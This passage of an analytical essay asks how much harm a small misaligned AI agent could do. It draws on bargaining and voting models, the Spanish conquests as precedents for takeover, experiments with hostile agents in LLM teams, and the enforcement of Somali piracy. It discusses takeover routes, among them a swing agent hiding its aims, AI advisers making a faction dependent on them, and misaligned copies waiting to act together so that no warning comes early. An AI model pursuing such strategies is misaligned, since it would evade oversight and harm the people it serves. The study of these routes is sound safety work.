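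These sums are far smaller than Nash's formula would give. South Korea produces about 1.6% of world output. If the North could destroy all of that and would lose its own economy in return, the formula would give it about 0.8% of world output, or roughly $900 billion a year. American aid averaged $100 million a year. North Korea had few or no warheads at the time, but its larger arsenal has not brought larger payments. Theft has been more profitable. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency in a single attack that the FBI attributed to North Korea, more than all the American aid of those 13 years.

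North Korea has also failed to get much of what it asked for. By 2019 it had tested six nuclear devices. At a summit in Hanoi that year, its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted the most important economic sanctions on the country. President Trump refused, and the talks ended without a deal.

North Korea's nuclear weapons have probably been more useful for deterrence than for extortion. No country has invaded it since the Korean War, although its alliance with China and its artillery near Seoul discouraged an attack long before it had a bomb. Its leaders would almost certainly lose power, and probably their lives, if they used nuclear weapons. Other governments therefore take its threat to respond to an invasion seriously, but have much less reason to believe that Kim would start a nuclear war because they refused to send him money.

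### When benefits don't match power

A threat can fail because the majority misjudges how willing the agent is to fight. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) models this problem as two states bargaining over territory. Either side can make offers or start a war. The winner takes everything, and a state's power is its chance of winning.

If each side knew how much the other would suffer from fighting, there would be no war. The side satisfied with the existing division would give the other just enough to make it prefer peace. If it has to guess how much is enough, a larger offer makes war less likely but leaves it with less territory if the other side accepts. It often does best to risk war by offering less than would guarantee peace.

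In his main example, Powell assumes that each side's cost of fighting is equally likely to be any value from zero to that of the whole territory. If g is the gap between a state's power and its share of the territory, the probability of war is g − g² for gaps up to one half, and 25% for larger gaps. The next table applies this to an agent that holds 1% of the territory.

| Agent's chance of winning a war | Gap | Probability of war |
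|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0% |
| 11% | 10 points | 9% |
| 21% | 20 points | 16% |
| 51% | 50 points | 25% |
| 91% | 90 points | 25% |

Suppose a war with the agent that has a 51% chance of winning would do the majority damage equal to half the territory's value. The majority could guarantee peace by offering 51% of the territory, but its best choice is to offer 26% and accept a 25% chance of war.

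The 25% ceiling depends on the assumed range of costs, but Powell shows that war is always least likely when benefits match power, provided neither side likes taking risks. An equal balance of power therefore does not guarantee peace if one side holds nearly all the benefits. An agent with 1% of both power and benefits has no reason to fight, but it becomes dangerous if its power grows quickly while its share of the benefits stays at 1%.

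Power in Powell's model is the chance of winning a war, so it doesn't include the ability to destroy without winning. North Korea has almost no chance of conquering South Korea while the United States defends the South. The gap between North Korea's power and its share of the benefits is therefore small despite its warheads, and the long peace is consistent with Powell's result. A misaligned agent that could ruin the world but not take it over would be in a similar position, except that it might not fear retaliation.

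When the agent's power exceeds its share of resources, the majority can close the gap by reducing that power or by giving the agent more resources. Powell assumes that concessions leave the balance of power unchanged. But if the agent spends what it receives on weapons, a concession that prevents war this year also increases the agent's power and makes its next demand larger.

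## Allies, swing members and agents that act alike

The bargaining models mostly treated the majority as a single party. But a majority often consists of rival groups, and a small agent can gain a lot of influence by helping one of them against another. How much it gains depends on how the others divide the remaining resources.

### Two percent of the votes

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, the members of a committee join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose votes turn it from a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

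Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a coalition needs more than half of the votes to win. Nobody can win alone, but any two members can win together, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each member comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, including the member with 2 votes.

If two votes move from one large member to the other, the members have 51, 47 and 2. The largest can now win alone, and the other two can't win without it. The largest member is pivotal in every order, so the smallest has no power, although it still has 2% of the votes.

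| Votes | Votes needed | Power of the largest | Power of the second | Power of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | More than half | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 51, 47, 2 | More than half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49, 49, 2 | Two thirds | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51, 47, 2 | All | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A member's power depends on the voting rule as well as on its share of the votes. If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the two large members must both agree, and the small member's vote never changes the result. If a decision must be unanimous, every member has a veto, regardless of size.

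A small agent gets this much power only when a few large blocs hold the rest of the votes. If the other 98% belongs to 98 members with one vote each, an agent with 2% has 2.02% of the power. When the other votes are similarly scattered, an agent with 10% has 11% of the power, one with 25% has 33%, and one with 40% has 66%. In general, an agent with a share s below one half has about s/(1 − s) of the power, so power is convex in share. Splitting the 40% agent into 40 independent members would cut their combined power from 66% to 40%.

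The index assumes that every order of joining is equally likely, so in the first example the two large members are as willing to work with the small one as with each other. If both refused to deal with the small agent because they knew it was misaligned, it would have no power. A misaligned swing member therefore needs to hide its aims or find a partner who cares more about beating the other large member than about what the small one wants.

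### Five hundred men in Mexico

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the best-known case of a small group using allies to defeat a much larger power. The following figures come from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo studies AI forecasting and isn't a historian.

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, so his force was roughly 0.01% of its population. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, marched to the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. But in mid-1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them.

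The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs. By May 1521, Cortés was ready to attack Tenochtitlan again, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies. The defenders had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. The Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army and less than 1% of everyone who fought.

The two sides may have been close enough in strength for such a small group to tip the balance. For example, if 95,000 allies and 1,000 Spaniards faced 100,000 Aztecs, each Spaniard had to be worth five local warriors to make the sides equal. That is quite possible, because the Spaniards had steel armour, horses, cannons and 13 boats on the lake around the city. If there were 80,000 allies and 300,000 Aztecs, each Spaniard had to be worth 220 warriors.

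Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed many people on all sides. Most Spaniards had some immunity from earlier exposure, so the epidemic increased their share of the surviving fighters. It also killed the emperor who had succeeded Cortés's hostage, and many local leaders, during the war.

### Who won the war?

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with only modest advantages. He thinks technology alone can't explain such conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He suggests the Spaniards also succeeded through skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. They judged well whom to ally with and when they could break a promise.

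The historian Matthew Restall emphasises the allies. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he describes Indigenous people who pursued their own political aims on both sides, in what was "in many respects a civil war". A 2021 article from Oxford University Press likewise criticises the story of 500 heroic Spaniards for leaving out tens of thousands of Indigenous fighters, guides and translators. Restall isn't alone in this view. A critical review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complains that he sometimes attacks straw men, because earlier historians had already dismantled much of what he argues against.

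The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Kokotajlo also says the allies were crucial, and neither he nor Restall believes the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. They differ on how much credit Cortés deserves for the alliance. If the war was mainly a conflict between local powers that a few foreigners joined, a small agent can do something similar only where such a conflict already exists. If skill was the main cause, a shrewd enough agent could succeed in many more places, because nearly every society has some divisions to exploit.

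Francisco Pizarro's conquest of Peru fits either account. He arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, when the Inca empire was suffering from a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor in an ambush, later killed him, and took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, who eventually rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards did not gain complete control until 1572.

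After readers stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. His main evidence is a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers and without help from a plague or a civil war. But Afonso also relied on local allies, and he took ports rather than empires, so his success supports a weaker claim than the conquests of Mexico and Peru do.

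Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few lucky successes, since Mexico and Peru were the two largest empires in the Americas. But some similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that came to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He had similar weapons but won no lasting allies, and only four of his men reached Mexico.

### What became of the allies

After their victory, the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. From the voting example, we would have expected them to lose influence, because when one of two large rivals disappears, the other no longer needs the swing member.

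They could do this partly because the allies were many separate states, which the Spaniards never had to face all at once. While still establishing control, the Spaniards used Indigenous armies to attack other peoples. Epidemics kept killing local people, while ships kept bringing settlers and soldiers from Spain. The allies fared very differently. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges for a long time, but it was still subject to the Spanish crown, and disease killed most of Mexico's Indigenous people over the following century.

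A misaligned agent might not have a country like Spain behind it, which could make its conquests much harder to keep. But the case shows that an agent can do harm far out of proportion to its initial share of resources. Each ally may have had good reason to accept help against a hated neighbour, even though nearly all of them ended up worse off. Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems could gain power similarly, by advising a human faction that defeats its rivals and then finds that it depends on its AI advisers.

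### Minorities that never give way

A small group can also change what everyone does, without force or allies, by refusing to change its own behaviour. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large such a committed minority has to be in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

The experimenters recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Members didn't know how large their group was and had no reason to prefer one name over another, but each group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then added people who had instructions to use the same alternative name every time.

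| Committed minority | Groups | Other members who had adopted the new name by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 5 | 6% on average |
| 25–31% | 5 | 72–100% |

The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

A minority of a quarter can win because people judge by a small sample. In the researchers' model, people use whichever name would have earned them more in their recent encounters, and a memory of about 12 encounters fit the data best. Suppose someone switches after at least six of their last 12 partners used the new name. If 10% of the group is committed and nobody else has switched yet, the chance of this is 0.05%. With 20% it is 1.9%, and with 25% it is 5.4%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others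 more likely to switch. This change sustains itself only above the tipping point, because below it people return to the old name faster than others switch to the new one.

This threshold applies to the total number of people who push the same name. A hundred independent agents with 0.25% of the group each would have the same effect as one agent with 25%, even without any contact, provided they all pushed the same name. If each pushed a different name, they would all fall far short of the threshold.

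Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal figure. Estimates from earlier theories and field studies ranged from 10% to 40%, and in their own model people with shorter memories are easier to sway. The experiment also used names that were equally good for everybody. When the researchers gave the people in their model a bias towards the existing convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger to change it. But most people would resist a harmful convention much more strongly than an unfamiliar name, unless they didn't recognise the harm.

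In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with language models. Each group had 24 copies of one model, or 48 in one case. The copies met in random pairs and chose between two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. They could see the results of their last few encounters but weren't told they belonged to a group. Once a group settled on one letter, the researchers added copies that always used the other.

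The critical size varied far more than in the experiment with people. For Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48, or 2%, was enough in one direction. For the older Llama 2, the committed agents had to make up as much as 67% of the group, which is a majority. One letter was usually much easier to establish than the other, and groups of Llama 3.1 even abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

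So there may be no single tipping point for AI systems. A share that is harmless in one group can change the behaviour of another, and the same group can be harder to push in one direction than the other. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a letter harms nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence about the critical size for a harmful convention among current systems.

### Hostile agents in a team

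Committed agents in these games want everyone to agree with them. A hostile agent may only want to stop the others from agreeing with each other, which takes fewer resources. Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980, when they were designing networks that could keep working after some computers failed.

Suppose three commanders must agree on whether to attack, and one of them may be a traitor. The first tells the second to attack. The third tells the second that the first ordered a retreat. The second commander can't tell whether the first gave two different orders or the third is lying. If there are four commanders and only one traitor, the loyal ones can compare what they heard and go with the majority. In general, a procedure can guarantee agreement only if hostile agents make up less than a third of the total.

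In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether teams of language models reach agreement when it is possible according to this theory. Fifteen honest agents had to settle on the same whole number between 0 and 50, and any number would do. The hostile agents tried to prevent this, some by proposing high numbers and others by proposing low ones. The table combines 30 runs for each number of hostile agents, split equally among runs of 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

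| Hostile agents | Share of the team | Runs in which all the honest agents agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 12% | 43% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% |
| 9 | 38% | 3% |

Two hostile agents, 12% of the team, prevented almost half of the agreements that the honest agents would otherwise have reached. Six prevented all of them, although they made up less than a third of the team. Harm was therefore about four times the hostile agents' share of the team, until they had prevented every agreement.

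A simple rule removed most of the problem by having each honest agent ignore the few highest and lowest proposals before choosing its own. When the rule discarded six proposals from each end, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs, whether there were zero, two or four hostile agents. Without the rule, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The test favored the rule because the hostile agents proposed extreme numbers, which the rule discarded. It might not have stopped hostile agents that chose numbers within the honest range. Even so, the same share of hostile agents greatly reduced agreement without the rule but did not reduce it with the rule.

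The agents in this experiment used a small model, but Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, got similar results with a larger one. They asked eight honest agents to agree on a number and added between one and four hostile agents. One hostile agent, 11% of the team, was enough to make agreement collapse. The honest agents ran out of time and almost never settled on a wrong number, because the game stopped early only if two thirds of all the agents voted to stop. With four hostile agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop.

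These experiments are hard for honest agents because no number is better than another, so they can rely only on what the others propose. They should do better when they can check an answer themselves, because then they don't have to believe the majority. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), teams of seven agents answered questions that included school mathematics problems. Simple agents that couldn't reason about the answers failed completely once more than two or three of the seven were malicious. Agents that used language models still performed well when six of the seven were malicious.

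The harm also depends on how the team is organised. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested faulty agents in teams connected in three different ways. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, but by 10.5% and 23.7% under the other two arrangements. Letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. A hostile share of 10% is therefore most dangerous where the other agents need everyone's cooperation and can't check anyone's work.

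### A thousand agents with one flaw

All of these experiments fix the number of hostile agents in advance. In a real population of AI systems, that number depends on how the systems were created. If thousands of agents are copies of one model and that model has a hidden flaw, they may all be misaligned. Agents that each hold a tiny share of resources could then amount to a single agent with a very large share.

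Suppose 1,000 AI agents each control 0.1% of all resources, and every model has a 1% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. Copies of one model are either all aligned or all misaligned. The next table compares the case where all the agents are copies of one model with cases where several models supply equal numbers of agents.

| Different models | Average misaligned share | Chance that at least one model is misaligned | Chance that misaligned agents hold at least 25% |
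|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | Almost 0% |

The average misaligned share is 1% in every row, so if harm is proportional to share, the number of models makes no difference. If misaligned agents need a quarter of all resources to do harm, a single model is about a hundred times as dangerous as ten different ones. But if one misaligned model is enough for a disaster, as with an attack that has to succeed only once, ten different models are about ten times as dangerous as one, because there are more chances for one of them to go wrong.

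The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be very similar. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer that can afford to train one can afford to run many copies. Most organisations will find it cheaper to buy access to an existing model than to train their own. Those that do train their own will probably copy methods that have already worked, since a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use existing AI systems to build the next ones, which may pass on their flaws.

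If he is right, a mix of 99% aligned and 1% misaligned AI systems is unlikely, because nearly all the systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. An aligned majority could guarantee its share by copying a misaligned minority, but that would offer little protection if there might be no aligned majority. Most of the expected harm would come from the chance that nearly all the systems are misaligned, and much would depend on whether developers aligned the first advanced system properly.

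One reply to Hubinger was that similar designs don't guarantee similar aims. Companies adapt models to different jobs with different training data, and this later training may affect whether a system is aligned. Hubinger answered that for a sufficiently general model, later training mostly selects which task it performs and doesn't change what it is trying to do. The table above assumes he is right about copies of one model. If later training matters more, a thousand specialised copies would behave more like many different models.

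### Acting alike and acting together

Copies that share a flaw can do harm at the same time without any plan, just as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers. But to seize and keep power, they would probably need to divide up tasks and respond to events, which takes coordination.

Christiano listed easier coordination as one way AI systems might gain an advantage over people, although he thought it probably wasn't a big problem. Agents with simple, explicit aims could state exactly what they wanted and strike a bargain. They might even merge into a single agent that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. Copies of one model might also easily predict one another.

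*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* gives reasons to doubt most of this. Modern AI systems may have no explicit goals to merge. In principle they could inspect one another's code, but with current knowledge that would be like people trying to build trust by looking at each other's brain scans. Similar training might give AI systems similar aims, but people still fight despite being very similar. Even identical copies can have conflicting interests. A thousand copies that each want money for themselves would be rivals, though they would share a goal if they all wanted more paperclips in the world.

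Experiments give mixed evidence on whether copies of one model can reach agreement. Berdoz and colleagues also ran 600 games without any hostile agents, and the copies reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of them. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present cut the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. But that model succeeded in 67.4% of its games overall, compared with 15.8% for a smaller model from the same family, so much of the difficulty may disappear as models improve. In Ashery and colleagues' game, even groups of 200 agents settled on a shared name without being instructed to.

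Ashery and colleagues also found that tests of one agent can miss how a group will behave. When tested individually, copies of some models showed no significant preference between two letters, but groups of the same copies settled on one letter much more often than the other. This happened because small differences in how they reacted to past successes and failures added up over many encounters. A developer who tests only one copy of a model could therefore miss a problem that appears when many copies interact.

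Hubinger worries most that misaligned copies would all wait to act. A lone misaligned agent might act early, before its rivals do or its developers replace it. If the rivals and the replacement share its aims, it loses little by waiting until all of them can act at once, so there might be no small, early failure to warn people. The critic who questioned his argument about training thought warnings would probably come anyway. Less capable systems might try to deceive people and get caught, or researchers might demonstrate the flaw before any system had acted on it.

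## When the majority stops the minority

If a majority copies a misaligned minority's strategy, it can hold the minority to roughly its own share of influence. But Christiano also remarked that the majority doesn't need to copy the minority if it can stop it. A town, for example, can catch a burglar and take back the goods without training burglars of its own. The burglar then does less harm than his share of the town's resources would suggest, and possibly none. Enforcement here means any such action by the majority, whether it prevents an act, interrupts it or punishes it afterwards.

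### A world where the rich can rob the poor

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) models a world without law, in which any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost and with no risk of failure. In the simplest version, a group's power is its total wealth, so it can rob any group that has less. Players who would neither gain nor lose stay out.

If one player has 99% of all wealth and another has 1%, the first takes everything. A misaligned agent facing a united majority would therefore displace nothing. Similarly, in the games of Taylor's Theorem 1, a majority can take nearly the whole prize.

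Things are less simple when the majority consists of many players who might rob one another. If three players have a third each, any two can rob the third. Robbery is impossible only if one player owns everything or two own half each. But some other divisions last because players look ahead. Suppose three players have a half, a quarter and a quarter. The richest could rob one of the others, but would then have three quarters and could rob the last one too. The last player foresees this, so they help the first victim resist. Together they have a half, which is enough to stop the richest.

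Jordan looked for a set of stable divisions such that no robbery can turn one stable division into another, and every unstable division can become a stable one through some robbery. When wealth is power, there is exactly one such set, which Jung (2008) describes in *Spatial Pillage Game*. In each stable division, every player's share is either zero or a power of one half (everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on).

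No robbery can turn one of these divisions into another. A player who moves from one power of one half to a larger one at least doubles its wealth, so the winners together gain at least as much as they started with. All of that gain comes from the losers, who must therefore have started with at least as much as the winners. The robbery would then fail, because it can succeed only if the winners start out richer than the losers.

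No power of one half equals 1%, so an agent with exactly 1% can't keep that share. The nearest stable holdings are 1/64 (1.56%) and 1/128 (0.78%). If a hundred players start with 1% each, 64 of them can rob the other 36 and end up with 1/64 each. If the victims are chosen at random, each player has a 64% chance of ending up with 1.56%, so its expected share is still 1%. But if the 64 know which player is misaligned and choose it as a victim, it ends up with nothing.

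A small agent can also survive because of rivalry among the others. Suppose eight players hold 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128 and 1/128 of the resources. Each except the last has exactly as much as all the players after it combined. If one of them robbed a poorer player, it could then rob the others poorer than itself. The poorer players therefore have a reason to defend one another, and they would defend a misaligned member too.

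Which holdings are stable depends on the rules. In a related game, Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, found that any division in which one player has half the wealth is stable, so an agent with 1% could keep it if another player had exactly half. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, also consider games in which the number of players on a side matters more than their wealth. With three players, in the stable outcome, two split everything and the third has nothing. Distance may not protect a small agent either. Jung added separate regions, so that players could combine their power only by meeting in one place, but found the same stable divisions when players could look ahead.

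In all these games, robbery uses up no resources. Rowat and Kerber think this suits contests in which everyone knows who is stronger and the weaker side gives in, as when merchant ships surrender to pirates. In Hirshleifer's model, by contrast, a majority spent nine units fighting an agent that had one. Jordan's players also care only about wealth, so they have no reason to target misaligned agents in particular, and a coalition strong enough to take a misaligned agent's resources can also take a harmless agent's.

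### Punishing only when others will join in

People who enforce a rule usually lose something by doing so, and one person who confronts an offender alone may lose a lot. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models how people might avoid this problem by first checking that others will help.

Their model concerns groups of 18 people who interact for 25 rounds on average. The first round has three stages:

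1. People who are willing to punish signal this to the others. The signal is expensive enough that it doesn't pay to send it and then do nothing.
2. Everyone chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating has a cost and produces a larger benefit, which the whole group shares equally.
3. If enough people have signalled, they jointly punish anyone who didn't cooperate. If too few have signalled, they do nothing.

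Later rounds have only the last two stages, and people cooperate if the group punished offenders the last time. Some still occasionally fail to cooperate, by mistake or because cooperating is unusually burdensome for them.

Each of n punishers bears a cost of k/n² to punish an offender, so their total cost is k/n. Ten people who confront a thief together are in much less danger than one person acting alone. The next table sets the cost of cooperating to one unit and k to 1.5, the researchers' main value.

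| Punishers | Cost to each, per offender | Total cost, per offender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

A lone punisher facing 17 offenders would lose 25.5 units in the first round, while four punishers facing 14 offenders would each lose only 1.3, plus 1.5 for the signal. A punished offender loses 1.5 units, more than it would lose by cooperating, so most offenders cooperate from then on. If cooperation produces twice what the cooperator gives up, each member then gains up to one unit in every later round.

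The same formula suggests that a majority can control a small minority of offenders at very little loss to itself, but that the loss grows faster than the offenders' share. Suppose there are 100 agents, and all the non-offenders help punish the offenders. Punishing one offender takes 0.015 units in total from the others. Punishing ten takes 0.17, about eleven times as much, and punishing fifty takes 1.5, about a hundred times as much.

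Willing punishers may still fail to find one another. Boyd and colleagues found that when group members are unrelated, a population with no punishers is stable, because the first few signal at a loss to themselves and find nobody to join them. Punishers do best in groups that have exactly enough of them, since punishment would stop if any one of them withdrew. They can spread from very small numbers if group members are slightly related, as in hunter-gatherer bands, and cooperation produces four times what cooperators put in. This works only if a group needs no more than four punishers. Even so, four out of 18 are enough to produce two thirds of the possible gains from cooperation.

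The result depends on offenders not fighting back. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that it fails when they do. A misaligned agent that can hurt its punishers has a reason to attack the first few who volunteer.

### Why enforcement may be too weak

A majority may agree that somebody should stop an offender without any member wanting to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everybody benefits from enforcement, including those who contributed nothing, so each member weighs the full burden of contributing against only a small part of the benefit.

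Suppose a naval patrol costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of losses, spread equally across a hundred countries. Each would save only $1 million, so none will pay for the patrol alone, although together they would save ten times its cost. If one country instead has 20% of the trade, it would save $20 million and should be willing to pay for the whole patrol. The other 99 then get the protection free. Enforcement is therefore more likely when one member of the majority is large enough to do it alone, and it may end when that member loses interest.

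Boyce and Bruner (2009) reach a similar conclusion about property in a world without government. Protecting property is a public good, and self-interested players contribute nothing to it. A king who taxes everyone can end all conflict over property, but he has a reason to keep the benefits for himself. The players would therefore prefer an agreement that lets them keep power themselves.

Boyd and colleagues' model partly avoids the free-rider problem because some groups have exactly as many punishers as they need. People who cooperate but never punish can spread, but they don't drive out the punishers, because cooperation would collapse and everyone would lose if there were too few. One member's choice can easily decide the outcome in a group of 18, but this is less likely among two hundred countries or thousands of shipping companies.

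### What Somali pirates cost

Piracy off Somalia is a good test because the pirates were few and poor, and nearly every trading country wanted them to stop. Attacks increased sharply in 2008. Hansen, an expert on Somali piracy, traces this partly to a financial crisis in Puntland, the region where most of the pirates were based, which left its government unable to pay the police.

Besley, Fetzer and Mueller (2015), in *The welfare cost of lawlessness*, used the prices companies paid to hire ships to estimate that the pirates, whose revenue was about $120 million, caused a welfare loss of more than $630 million.

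A 2012 draft of *The Welfare Cost of Lawlessness* describes the method. The economists collected about 24,000 contracts for ships that carry dry goods such as grain and iron ore. Each contract gave the ship's size, the daily price, and where the voyage began and ended. A computer program found the shortest sea route between those places, and the economists counted a voyage as exposed to piracy if that route passed through the waters around Somalia.

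They then compared prices on exposed and unexposed routes before and after May 2008, when insurers declared the area a war risk. Attacks rose from an average of 2.8 a month before that date to 17.1 afterwards. The comparison needed unexposed routes because shipping prices fell everywhere in the financial crisis later that year. For example, if prices had fallen from 100 to 60 on unexposed routes but only to 66 on exposed ones, piracy would have made the exposed routes 10% more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

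Before May 2008, average prices on the two groups of routes were not significantly different. Afterwards, exposed routes cost about 15% more in a simple comparison, and 8% to 12% more once the economists had allowed for other influences. The weather provides further evidence that pirates were responsible. Pirates attack from small, low boats that can't cope with strong monsoon winds. Hiring a ship through the area was about 14% cheaper in months when weather kept them ashore, and this pattern didn't exist before 2008.

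The economists counted only the resources that people used up because of the piracy, such as the labour of guards. They left out the pirates' revenue because it moved money from one group to another. If that revenue also counts as harm, the total is at least $750 million and the damage ratio is about 6. Without it, the ratio is about 5.

The earlier draft's abstract gave a higher loss of $0.9 billion to $3.3 billion, and its introduction also described the loss as well above $630 million. IGC, a research centre that helped pay for the study, published a summary by the same economists that explains part of the difference. The higher range measures extra spending on shipping, and its upper end includes some of the cost of naval operations. The $630 million estimate leaves out those operations, the trade that companies gave up because of higher prices, and any costs that shipowners absorbed,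 so it is best read as a minimum. The higher range gives a damage ratio of 7.5 to 27.5.

According to the same summary, a 0.8% tax on hiring ships would have raised as much money as the pirates received, whereas piracy raised prices by at least 8%. The difference went to guards, insurance, negotiations and repairs, so most of the harm came from the victims' efforts to protect themselves. Besley and colleagues argue that protecting each ship separately is less efficient than making the whole area safe, but making it safe requires somebody to pay for a benefit everyone shares.

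### How the attacks stopped

In the 2012 draft's simple model, a pirate attacks if the chance of success multiplied by the value of a captured ship exceeds the cost of trying. If the ratio of cost to value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the number of attacks is proportional to the chance of success. Halving that chance halves both the number of attacks and the share of attacks that succeed, so the number of captured ships falls by three quarters.

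According to RUSI's *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence*, pirates attacked over 1,000 vessels between 2005 and 2011 and captured more than 200, a success rate of about 20%. If guards and patrols had cut that rate to 5%, the model implies that pirates would have attacked a quarter as many vessels and captured one sixteenth as many.

The real decline was even larger. Pirates made more than 200 attacks a year between 2009 and 2011, but captured only three commercial ships between mid-2012 and the end of 2025. The decline coincided with naval patrols by several coalitions, armed guards on merchant ships, and advice to sail faster and further from the coast. RUSI credits the combination of these measures, but they all spread at about the same time, so the decline alone isn't enough to determine how much each one contributed.

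RUSI cites an estimate that piracy cost the world economy almost $7 billion in 2011, nearly 60 times the $120 million that Besley and colleagues used for the pirates' yearly revenue. It comes from the One Earth Future Foundation, whose earlier reports Besley and colleagues had criticised for not comparing costs with what they would have been without piracy. Naval costs are especially hard to measure, since a navy has to pay its crews whether or not they are chasing pirates. But on any of these estimates, other people lost several times what the pirates gained.

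### How they came back

Piracy has returned on a smaller scale. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports five incidents off Somalia in 2025 and 13 in the first seven months of 2026, or about 22 a year, roughly a tenth of the peak rate. gCaptain's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026) reports two more attacks in a single week in August, and ABC News' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026) reports another capture. By 23 September, pirates had taken six commercial ships since late April and still held four, with more than 60 sailors.

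Patrols had weakened by then. Navies had been sending fewer warships to the area since 2021, and in 2026 they moved others to the Strait of Hormuz and the southern entrance of the Red Sea, where the Houthis had attacked shipping. More merchant ships were also passing Somalia because of the war with Iran, and higher oil prices made tankers more valuable targets.

Shipping companies had relaxed too. In January 2023 the industry stopped classing the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area, and companies increasingly cut spending on protection. None of the six captured ships had armed guards. How strongly this suggests that guards prevent capture depends on how many other ships carried them. Suppose guards made no difference. If half of all ships had them, the chance that all six captured ships lacked them would be about 1.6%. If only a tenth had them, the chance would be 53%, and the lack of guards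 on the captured ships would be very weak evidence that guards help.

The earlier success may have helped cause the relapse. Enforcement had made piracy unprofitable, but it hadn't changed conditions in Somalia, and a new generation of pirates hadn't learned that attacks were hopeless. After years without captures, guards and patrols looked like a waste of money. A majority that suppresses a threat this way has to keep paying for enforcement even after the threat seems to be gone.

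In *Somali Pirates Are Back*, Lefevre (2026) doubts that the old naval coalition will return. NATO ended its patrols in 2016 and has concentrated on defending its own territory since Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States is occupied with Asia and the Gulf, and European navies have few ships to spare. Lefevre proposes that countries near Somalia take the lead, with outside help in surveillance and information sharing. This fits Olson's argument, because those countries have more to gain from safe waters than distant ones. But many of them lack the ships and courts to act alone.

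### What enforcement can and can't reach

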